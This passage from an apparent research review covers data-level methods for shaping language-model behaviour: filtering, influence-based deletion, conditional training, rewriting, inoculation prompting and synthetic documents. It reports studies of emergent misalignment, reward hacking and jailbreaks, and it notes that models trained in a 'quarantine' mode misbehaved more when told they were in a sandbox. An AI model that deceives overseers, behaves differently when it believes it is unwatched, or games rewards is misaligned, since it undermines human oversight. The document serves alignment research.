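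Chen and colleagues got a smaller effect. They pretrained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered corpora of equal size and tested them on WMDP questions about weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would score 25 percent, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. The rest remained either because the filter missed relevant documents or because general science was enough to answer some of the questions. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy.

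Deletion can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could therefore recover much of what the filter removed.

### Why a missing behaviour gets filled in

Only a few papers report which mutations appeared in a particular bird flu experiment, and the mutations can't be deduced from general virology. If a filter removes those papers, any answer the model gives will be a guess.

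Even if a model's training data contains no text about AI, other text can influence whether the model hides a mistake from its supervisor. The data still includes employees, schoolchildren and politicians who hid their mistakes, and others who admitted them. In the formula from the first section, the probabilities of all the characters must add up to one, so deleting AI characters makes the remaining characters more likely. The model always produces some continuation, so there is no real behavioural equivalent of an unknown fact.

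O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction to explain why filtering worked for biology when other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models less robust. They speculate that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can comply with a harmful request or write something toxic without precise knowledge.

Models can recover some facts too, so the distinction is one of degree. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), removing every document annotated as stating a fact lowered accuracy on 50 facts by only 9 points. Some of the documents that mattered more taught the usual pattern of answers to that kind of question. *Rewriting History* (2025), however, reports that removing relevant documents suppressed learning of the tested items. These results suggest that deleting a whole topic, as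 O'Brien and colleagues did, is safer than trying to find and delete the sentences that state a fact.

The filtered model from Tice and colleagues gives some evidence about what shapes a model's behavior after documents are deleted. It was trained on almost no text about AI but still preferred good actions to bad ones, presumably because of what it learned from text about people. It also did better on this test than the model trained on unfiltered text.

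The results of the personality tests were apparently less favourable. Tice and colleagues used a questionnaire called TRAIT, which covers ordinary traits such as extraversion and the "dark" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Two of the four responses to each question express the trait, so guessing gives a score of 50 percent. When told that it was an AI, the filtered model apparently scored worse than the untouched model on the dark traits, and close to chance. Tice and colleagues take this to mean that the model hadn't clearly learned how an AI should behave. A model could also score near chance because it didn't understand the questions, so this result is weaker evidence than the main test. Still, it fits the view that deletion removes bad examples without teaching the model what should replace them.

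Deletion may be more useful against knowledge that would help a badly disposed model succeed. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage, hoping to make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. The biology results support the effect on capability much more than the effect on inclination, and only for models that can't look the papers up.

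### Choosing documents by their influence

A filter that selects documents by subject may delete many that have no effect on the disposition and miss others that do. Training data attribution tries to estimate each document's effect directly. In the version based on influence functions, the score of a document is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here φ measures the behaviour, ℓ is the model's prediction error on the document, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the parameters would increase φ or ℓ fastest. Training on the document moves the parameters to reduce ℓ, and the score is high if that movement would also increase φ. H describes how the total error curves around the trained model and corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. The score is only an estimate, so testing it requires deleting the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring the behaviour.

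Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied deletion to OLMo 2 7B's preference training data, which consists of 378,341 pairs of a better and a worse answer. After training on these pairs, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Their method takes less compute than influence functions. It compares the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, and ranks the pairs by how closely the difference resembles the shift towards harmful compliance.

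Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as better than the refusal. The researchers tried deleting these pairs, and also tried swapping the labels, which turns an offending example into a counterexample. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. With no change to the data it was 7.6 percent.

| Pairs changed | Deleted at random | Deleted by rank | Swapped at random | Swapped by rank |
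|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 12,000 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 30,000 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Deleting the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the data, removed well over half of the harmful responses without lowering the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following. Deleting random pairs made little difference. This is the clearest success for targeted deletion. Swapping reduced harmful responses more than deletion did at 30,000 pairs, but less at smaller sizes, and it lowered the mathematics score from 72.5 to about 68 percent. Swapping random pairs also reduced harmful responses. The model had almost never complied with harmful requests before this stage of training, so part of the benefit may have come from weakening the stage in general.

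The result covers one behaviour in one model family, and the cause was unusually easy to remove because a limited set of mislabelled pairs had taught the model to comply. Paulo and colleagues studied a broader trait, misalignment, using finetuning data in which every example was bad advice. Deleting a random fifth of the data barely changed the misalignment rate of 45 percent. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it only to about 40 percent, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55 percent. They averaged each condition over 12 training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these results.

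Attribution found real differences between the examples, but deleting the most influential ones did little because many of the rest had much the same effect. Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment declined gradually from the top tenth to the bottom, without a sharp break between harmful and harmless examples, and even the low-influence examples made a model misaligned when it trained on them alone.

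Deletion on a much larger scale can work if most of the data is redundant for other purposes. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on a public collection of assistant conversations, a small share of them toxic. The model's score for "evil" answers rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. When they finetuned on only the 5 percent of conversations ranked as safest, the score was 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as it did with all the data. But the trait was rare to begin with, and a model trained on far fewer conversations also has fewer chances to learn it.

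All three of these experiments on behaviour used finetuning or preference data, with at most a few hundred thousand examples. A disposition learned in pretraining could depend on millions of documents, many of which never mention AI. Attribution is also harder for long documents, because the few words that matter can be lost among the rest. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes this kind of noise for long unsafe outputs. Tice and colleagues list tracing alignment to particular pretraining documents as future work.

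### Deletion means training again

Deleting documents does not change a model that has already trained on them. Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget content, but Chen and colleagues note that these may fail to remove it fully without damaging other abilities. The remaining option is to retrain the model without the documents, which takes about 20,000 H100 hours for a run like those of Tice and colleagues.

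By comparison, their late addition of good documents took a billion tokens of training, or roughly 36 H100 hours assuming the same compute per token. A developer could test several hundred sets of added documents with the compute needed to test one change to a pretraining filter. This difference matters because neither method works perfectly the first time. Chen and colleagues could compare their filters properly only by pretraining models on the filtered data, and the filter that looked best on labelled documents was part of the combination that failed.

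Attribution adds a step because the developer first needs a trained model to compute the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from other models helped them choose what to delete from Olmo's data, but not as well as Olmo's own scores did. A developer therefore can't count on a small model to find the documents that most affect a large one.

Deletion requires much less retraining when the offending documents come late in training. Xiao and Aranguri had to repeat only the preference stage, starting from a saved copy of the model. O'Brien and colleagues varied their midtraining filter while keeping the pretraining filter the same. A developer with a saved copy from the end of pretraining could do this too, without repeating pretraining.

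## Can offending text be kept if it is labelled or rewritten?

Deleting a document also removes anything useful in it. A developer can instead keep the document and change what the model learns from it by labelling the bad parts, rewriting them with an explanation, or adding a prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour. Several teams have found that this works better than deletion against toxic language and harmful requests, at least in small models. There is less evidence on broader dispositions. In one experiment on a 120-billion-parameter model, much of the unwanted behaviour returned when a prompt merely resembled the context the behaviour was supposed to be confined to.

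### Conditional training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of using automatic ratings during pretraining, including filtering. Their models were very small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They trained each model either to avoid offensive language, to avoid revealing personal information, or to write Python code that follows the language's style guide.

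The method that did best overall was conditional training, which has four steps:

1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and score each one automatically. For offensive language, the scorer was a classifier trained on online comments.
2. Put a "good" marker before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
3. Train the model on all of the text, markers included, with the usual next-token objective.
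4. When the model generates text, start it with the "good" marker and stop it from producing the "bad" one.

If t is the text that follows a prompt x, an ordinary model learns a mixture:

P(t | x) = P(good | x) × P(t | good, x) + P(bad | x) × P(t | bad, x)

Conditional training teaches the model separate distributions for good and bad text, and starting the prompt with the "good" marker makes it sample only from P(t | good, x). The model uses the same parameters for both kinds of text, so it can still learn grammar and facts from the bad text.

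For offensive language, conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing bad output on every task, and it beat conditional training on code style. But on the personal-information and code tasks, filtering reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did, judging by how far the model's predictions diverged from those of the much larger GPT-3. Filtering was still the only method that matched ordinary pretraining on one measure of writing working code.

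Korbak and colleagues also used another model to search for prompts that would draw out bad output. The conditionally trained models and the filtered models generally resisted best, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

These results are hard to extend to a disposition such as deception. A scorer can usually recognise an insult from one sentence, but a story in which an AI slowly wins its operators' trust to escape may contain no sentence that looks bad on its own. The labels would have to be based on the whole story. The same scorers also chose the labels and graded the output, so the grades would miss anything the labels missed.

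### Toxic text and later correction

Bad text may be useful even without labels. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the abusive forum 4chan. They trained two models at each toxic share from 0 to 25 percent, in steps of five percentage points.

Their hypothesis concerns how a network stores concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

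Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length one. A value near 1 means that pushing the model away from concept i also pushes it away from, or towards, some other concept. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has read very little toxic text can't be steered away from toxicity without side effects.

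In the 1-billion-parameter models, the team used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the text is toxic. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25 percent toxic text than in the one trained on clean text. But the model trained on toxic text had more attention heads (components that move information between words) with very accurate probes, and steering, the main correction method, needs only a few such heads. Steering shifts the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

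The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent toxic text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on a set of prompts about demographic groups. Loss is the prediction error on ordinary web text, so a rise suggests the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
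| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Finetuning on conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Strong steering damaged it a lot, so its score of 2.6 is weaker evidence for keeping toxic data than it looks. The weak steering result is better evidence, because the weakly steered model trained with toxic data had both lower toxicity and lower loss than the strongly steered clean model.

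After steering, toxicity fell as the share of toxic text rose to 10 percent, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, the toxicity score on these prompts was lowest at 15 percent. Finetuning on conversations made little difference at any share. Li and colleagues say that practitioners should find the right amount by experiment, and these results give no reason to think that 10 percent would suit a corpus of trillions of tokens.

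Optimised jailbreaks are strings of text designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, they succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the toxic one. With 200 prompts, that difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Rewriting keeps the subject of an offending document but changes the lesson. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite those that scored between 1 and 3. One original page was about a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why people did it.

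The team rewrote pages that scored 4 or 5 as conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. They then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a warning tag at a random 5 percent or so of the positions in harmful text. The tags work much like the "bad" marker in conditional training.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and all went through post-training that included refusals. Right after post-training, they refused nearly every harmful request, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. So the team finetuned each model on school mathematics problems, which weakens refusals even though the problems are harmless, and tested again. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above it.

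| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded, in percent |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 38.8 |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6 |
| Refusal conversations added | 25.1 |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0 |
| Warning tags added | about 8 |

Deleting all but the safest pages made the model less safe, but adding back rewritten versions of some deleted pages made it safer than the untouched model. The rewritten pages lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 10.2 points, the refusals by 8.5 and the moral lessons by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain. These amounts could change if the components were added in a different order.

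The tags produced the biggest drop, but it may have relied partly on SafeBeam, a way of generating text that keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag. The paper doesn't specify whether the model used SafeBeam when it reached the 8 percent figure. Tags introduced only in post-training left the rate at about 30 percent, so the benefit depended on having them in pretraining.

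Rewriting overlaps with adding counterexamples. A refusal conversation made from a harmful page is a new document that shows the wanted behaviour, and the harmful page mainly supplies the topic. But because the topics come from the corpus, the developer doesn't have to think of them. Rewriting is a lot of work, though. The team produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, while the largest addition by Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens of good documents. Tice and colleagues also point out that their approach needs no new algorithms.

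### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers varied when these measures began. They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, this time on 600 billion tokens each. They started the models on only safe text and added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training, or never.

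With ordinary sampling, in which the program picks each token at random from the ten most likely, base models were safest when the measures began 20 or 60 percent of the way through training, and least safe when the measures were never used. After finetuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 percent worked best. With SafeBeam, it was usually best to start at the beginning, perhaps because the model then had more time to learn what the tags meant. A later start, however, gave better protection against optimised jailbreaks.

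A later start also meant fewer tokens of rewritten text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Sam and colleagues reply that the safest model was not the one trained on the most rewritten text. This rules out the possibility that more rewritten text always makes a model safer, but the same result could occur if an intermediate amount worked best. A developer can reasonably conclude that the measures help and needn't be present from the first token, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to copy.

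On a trivia test, the model trained with the measures from the beginning answered 12.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 6.0 percent for the model trained only on safe text. Their average scores over seven benchmarks were closer, at 37.2 and 36.1 percent, so the rewritten pages seem to have helped mainly with factual knowledge.

### Does filtering make a model harder to correct?

Li and colleagues argue that a model needs a good internal representation of a behaviour before anyone can steer it away from that behaviour. The safe-only models fit this explanation well, because a model that has never read about a kind of harm has little basis for recognising a request for it. The model that Tice and colleagues trained with bad stories throughout also fits, because it behaved better after post-training than their untouched model.

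Other filtering results fit this pattern less well. Korbak and colleagues' filtered models did well even against prompts designed to make them misbehave. Tice and colleagues' filtered model chose fewer bad actions than the unfiltered model before post-training. The gap was smaller after post-training but didn't disappear, which suggests that deleting text about AI hadn't made the model much harder to correct.

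Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful. In Tice and colleagues' test, the question describes both actions, and the model only has to choose between them. Their filtered model was also still trained on text about human liars, so it presumably represents deception quite well. By contrast, keeping only the safest pages removes most of the text from which a model could learn to recognise harm.

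The corrections also differed. Li and colleagues aimed theirs directly at toxicity, while Tice and colleagues' post-training barely covered deception, so a better representation of deception would have had little correction to assist. A fair test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training on deception and compare how much each improved, but none of these experiments did that.

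Sam and colleagues' probe results are a further problem for the explanation. The probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly the earlier the measures began, yet with ordinary sampling the safest models were those where the measures began later. SafeBeam, which uses the representation of harm directly, usually worked best with an early start. A clear representation therefore seems to help when the correction uses it, but a model that distinguishes harmful text very well can still write it.

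### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer requests the bad behaviour in training examples by adding an instruction to them, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the developer leaves the instruction out after training, the model shows much less of that behaviour than if it had trained on the examples alone.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless illustration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and all capitals, placing the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. Without the instruction, the finetuned model answered other questions in English, but often in capitals. Because the instruction already told the model to use Spanish, the model learned mainly to use capitals.

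They then applied this to emergent misalignment caused by training on examples of insecure code, reward hacking, or a preference for unpopular art and music. The same "malicious, evil" instruction greatly reduced the general misbehaviour in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow habit in their training examples, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad behaviour less surprising. In standard training, the push to raise a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If an instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and there is less pressure on the model to change in general. If this is right, the wording should also matter, and a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no protective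 effect. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the instructions that drew out the bad behaviour most strongly before training gave the best protection afterwards.

This protection is incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction still gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts, including a benign one. Some of the general misbehaviour had become tied to a certain kind of instruction, and it returned when the models were given a similar one.

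### Inoculation midtraining

A more distinctive context might be harder to trigger by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) created a new token for a "quarantine" mode. They first had to teach the model what the token meant, because an instruction the model doesn't understand gives no protection.

They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents describe AIs that behave badly in quarantine mode and normally outside it. In one, a user reports jaw pain and heaviness in the left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the AI did this only because it was in quarantine mode, and would otherwise have sent the user to emergency care.

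After a round of ordinary conversations, the team finetuned the model on 18,447 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, telling it in the system prompt that it was in quarantine mode. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21 percent of cases, against 49 percent for a comparison model that had not been trained on the documents. On six tests of other misalignment, the average rates were 17 and 41 percent, respectively.

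Harmless habits spread more freely. In some versions of the data, the bad advice was written in German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean English, and the model kept using these styles outside quarantine mode. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, still did better overall. It reduced risky advice further, did about as well on the other tests, and allowed the capitals and verse to spread more.

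The new method did better than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement learning experiment, where the model was rewarded only for dangerous advice. With documents covering three kinds of misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate stayed close to zero in every run when the model was tested outside quarantine mode. With inoculation prompting, the misbehaviour spread in at least one run. Inoculation prompting again did better when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions.

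Part of the benefit came from simply having a special mode. When the documents described an AI that talked about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge in quarantine mode, or one that behaved well in both modes, misalignment rates after finetuning still fell by an average of 9 points for risky advice and 13 for the other tests. These harmless documents did not reliably protect the model in reinforcement learning.

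The method was also sensitive to its settings, which the team had tuned only for the 120-billion-parameter model. It didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and on a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced general misalignment but made no notable difference to risky advice. More documents didn't always help. In a separate set of runs, the rate of risky advice was lowest, at 26 percent, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 38 percent with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with so many documents the examples of bad behaviour began to outweigh the statements confining it to quarantine mode.

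The most serious problem is that ordinary words could trigger the quarantined behavior. The team told the model that it was an AI assistant in some named mode, without using the new token. The table gives the resulting misalignment rates in percent.

| Mode named in the prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 |
| Sandbox | 38 | 27 |
| Simulation | 43 | 33 |
| Quarantine | 51 | 37 |

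Before the finetuning on bad advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0 and 2 percent, so the words alone didn't cause the misbehaviour. The word "sandbox" matters most in practice because it is the usual name for the closed environment where developers run AI agents. An agent truthfully told that it was working in a sandbox might behave considerably worse than it did in a test that didn't use the word.

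*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes a variation that needs no midtraining documents. The developer trains the new token to stand for the bad trait, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The developer then uses the token as the entire system prompt during finetuning and deletes it before releasing the model. Nobody could then trigger the behaviour with the token itself, but a related English word might still trigger it, since that is how the misbehaviour returned in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

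## What must the added documents say?

Added documents should describe the wanted behaviour directly and consistently, and it probably helps to explain the reasons for it. Whether they look like genuine web pages seems to matter much less. The word "counterexample" is a little misleading, because a developer trying to discourage deception can easily produce documents that are mostly about deception.

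### Denial repeats the claim

The quarantine documents in the previous section had a version of this problem, since their bad examples seemed to outweigh the explanations. An ordinary denial carries a similar risk because "The assistant did not hide the error" contains nearly all the words of "The assistant hid the error". Training makes the model better at predicting the sentence, but the training objective doesn't separately mark the denied event as false, so the model has to learn that from the word "not" and the surrounding text.

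In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, varying the number of people and the wording separately. The misleading wording led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson even when the training text kept the true count of 24. This suggests that correcting one detail of a misleading story may not be enough if the rest stays the same, though the study didn't test denials.

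*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of medical misinformation, gives some evidence in the other direction. It compared how often models repeated unsupported medical claims with how often their training corpora supported those claims. The share of matching documents that supported a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number of supporting documents did. So documents that don't support a claim may offset some of those that do. This is only a correlation, however, and some of the documents that didn't support a claim were irrelevant to it. In one corpus, most of the pages that matched a claim about masks and oxygen were about things like spa treatments.

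Added documents can mention the bad action and still work. The good documents that Tice and colleagues added also explained why the AI had avoided the bad option, and they worked very well. However, those documents mainly described the AI's good action.

Developers at two companies try to keep bad conduct out of their documents. Kutasov and colleagues tell the model that writes the documents never to show Claude or another real AI model acting against Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave). Otherwise, the trained model might learn that this is how it acts. They do welcome documents that criticise the constitution.

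Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes many early documents in which a character criticised Gemini for some action and then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. The team thinks this sent the trained model a muddled signal, so it told the model writing the documents to avoid that plot. Both rules are sensible precautions, but neither team reports comparing models trained with and without the banned material.

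Suppose a developer wants a model to admit its mistakes. Here is a badly worded document for that purpose (both examples are invented):

> Contrary to rumour, the assistant did not hide its mistake. Users had accused it of deleting the log to cover up a failed update. It did not lie to the engineer, and AI systems do not conceal their errors.

And here is a better one:

> The update failed at ten past two. The assistant stopped the job, told the engineer on duty that its own script had erased a column, and attached the log. It explained that she couldn't repair the table without knowing what had happened, and that a report that hid the mistake would have wasted her night.

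The first document contains four accusations and never describes what the assistant did. If a model learned only which ideas go together, it would connect assistants with deleted logs and lies. The second document describes the good action and mentions the bad alternative only briefly, as part of the reason. A rough check is to cross out every "not" and "untrue" and see what a model would learn from the remaining text.

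### Directness, consistency and realism

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of synthetic documents matter, although they aimed to implant false facts rather than dispositions. They started with poor documents. Some contradicted the description of the invented world, many supported it only vaguely, and there were obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the documents into several versions, each concentrating on a different fault. Making the documents more consistent with the description, or making them support it more directly, led the model to adopt the false fact much more often. Making them more realistic helped much less.

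The team also changed the apparent sources in its finished documents. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited believable invented ones, and a third had no affiliations. These changes made no real difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered some scores, especially on a test written in highly technical language. But this edit often made the documents more generic as well, so it is hard to know which change lowered the scores.

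The benefit of variety mentioned in the first section appeared only on some tests. The team kept the number of documents fixed and varied how many different prompts it used to generate them. This made little difference when the team asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly affected how the model used the fact in other settings. A developer who tests a model only by asking about its values could therefore miss most of the benefit.

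Some claims are also easier to teach than others. Across 24 false facts, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted how well the training worked, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests (1 would be perfect prediction). The model's own 1-to-10 rating of the fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor. If dispositions work similarly, it should be easier to strengthen behaviour that the model already treats as fairly likely for an AI than to teach behaviour it treats as very unlikely.

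*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that realism does matter, because language models are good at working out where a text came from and so should recognise machine-written stories that nothing else in the corpus mentions. It speculates that a model could come to mistrust its developers as a result. A reply to the post cites the finding that changing the sources made little difference. It adds that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic, and says this probably wouldn't make the stories less effective.

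The result on sources answers only part of the objection, because a language model wrote every version of those documents. The test with the poor documents is more relevant because their placeholders made them plainly artificial. Removing such signs helped much less than fixing the content. Still, most of these experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and a more capable model might respond differently to text that looks artificial.

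Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether to put the content into documents or conversations. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations worked as well as documents if they trained the model to predict both the user's words and the assistant's. Training only on the assistant's words, which is the usual practice, worked less well.

Kutasov and colleagues converted several sets of documents about Claude's constitution into conversations. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination than models trained on the conversations, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. They suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, while a conversation full of new information might teach it that the assistant makes things up. Part of the difference could also come from which side of the conversation the model was trained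 on.

### Teaching traits to Gemini

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team applied similar methods to dispositions in a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team generated forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, then finetuned the model on conversations in which the assistant shows those traits.

The tests were quite different from the training conversations, in which users asked for difficult advice. One test checked whether the model, playing a therapist, would come to endorse a client's delusions. In another, it had strong incentives to break rules while completing a task. In a third, it had access to emails and faced a conflict over its goals or autonomy. In the last, an auditing model tried for five turns to make it violate a trait. The training conversations improved results on all the tests.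 The documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations.

Getting the documents to work took many weeks, and the team's advice comes mainly from comparing the batches that worked with those that didn't. It recommends that the writing model settle three things before it starts:

- which trait the document is about
- what Gemini does because of that trait
- how the document makes clear why the action reflects the trait, for example by having someone quote Gemini's explanation

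A model should then criticise each draft harshly and preferably rewrite it from scratch. If money is short, the team recommends spending most on this step, since a strong model can turn even a poor draft into a good document if it can replace all of it.

The team also suspects that a short list of traits is a poor starting point. The version that worked best also explained how to balance the traits against each other and when not to act on them. Without this explanation, the writing model tended to force traits into situations where they didn't belong. If every training example calls for a trait, the trained model can learn to show it all the time. This happened with an early set of conversations meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each conversation was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What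 is 1+1?"

Similarly, if every document about an AI that reports problems contains a problem to report, the model may learn to raise false alarms. It seems sensible to include some documents in which the AI checks, finds nothing wrong and carries on with its work.

Google DeepMind didn't run comprehensive ablations of these recommendations, so some may be unnecessary. It did run a controlled comparison on two habits that appeared in more than 20 percent of its training conversations. The first was opening with sympathy for the user's feelings, which the team suspected of encouraging the model to accept delusions. Removing those conversations and retraining lowered the model's rate of such openings from 26 to 20 percent but hardly changed how often it endorsed delusions. The second was opening by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Removing those examples lowered the rate of these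 openings from 52 to 41 percent, again with little change in the delusion score. A model can therefore learn repeated habits from synthetic text without a safety test detecting them.

### Stories and short documents

Tice and colleagues got poor results from fiction, while Kutasov and colleagues report that stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour in Claude models. The two sets of documents differed in several ways, including length.

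Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories during midtraining. One consisted of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other contained shorter stories with a virtuous character whose name was an invented token. The character followed a list of principles in many places, periods and conflicts. In both sets, the good character was often not the main one.

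The average lengths in this table are arithmetic on the published totals.

| Documents | Number written | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, short documents about high-stakes choices | about 7.5 million | about 740 |
| Tice and colleagues, stories about the invented character | 28,872 | about 12,000 |
| Tice and colleagues, rewritten novels | 5,219 | about 169,000 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, stories about a psychologically healthy AI | about 12,000 | about 2,500 |

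The short documents led to far less misalignment than either set of stories. The novels came to 881 million tokens and the short documents used in midtraining to about 500 million, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. The stories about the invented character seemed to help when the prompt told the model to be that character, since its misalignment rate was lower than the untouched model's. But all the models in this comparison had filtered training text, and filtering alone had already lowered the rate, so the stories may have contributed little to the improvement.

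Tice and colleagues accept that the results may have been poor because the stories were less similar to the test. But similarity can't fully explain when stories work, because Kutasov and colleagues' stories worked even though they were not about blackmail or the other temptations in their tests. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations with users.

The share of the text that is about the AI probably matters as well, since much of a story is plot and scenery. The models could process only 16,384 tokens at once during midtraining, so an average-length novel would have had to be split into more than ten pieces, and the AI companion may barely appear in some of them. The stories that worked for Claude were much shorter, which fits this explanation.

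Model size is another difference. Tice and colleagues suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply the example of a kind character in a gentle story to a high-stakes choice. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that their documents had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried, although larger models did respond. But size alone can't explain the earlier result, because a model of the same 6.9-billion-parameter design learned a great deal from the short documents. A small model may need examples closer to the situation in which it will have to act.

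Finally, the stories written for Claude included the character's reasons, narrating the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a hard conversation. A novel about a loyal AI companion would usually show what the AI does but not what it thinks. Kutasov and colleagues think the psychological content was important, but they concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

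None of these experiments varied one of the four factors while holding the others fixed. Tice and colleagues propose generating the invented character's stories from the same source material as the short documents. If the stories still did worse, similarity to the test would be a less convincing explanation. Shortening the stories without changing their events would then test the effect of density.

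### Demonstrations, reasons and descriptions

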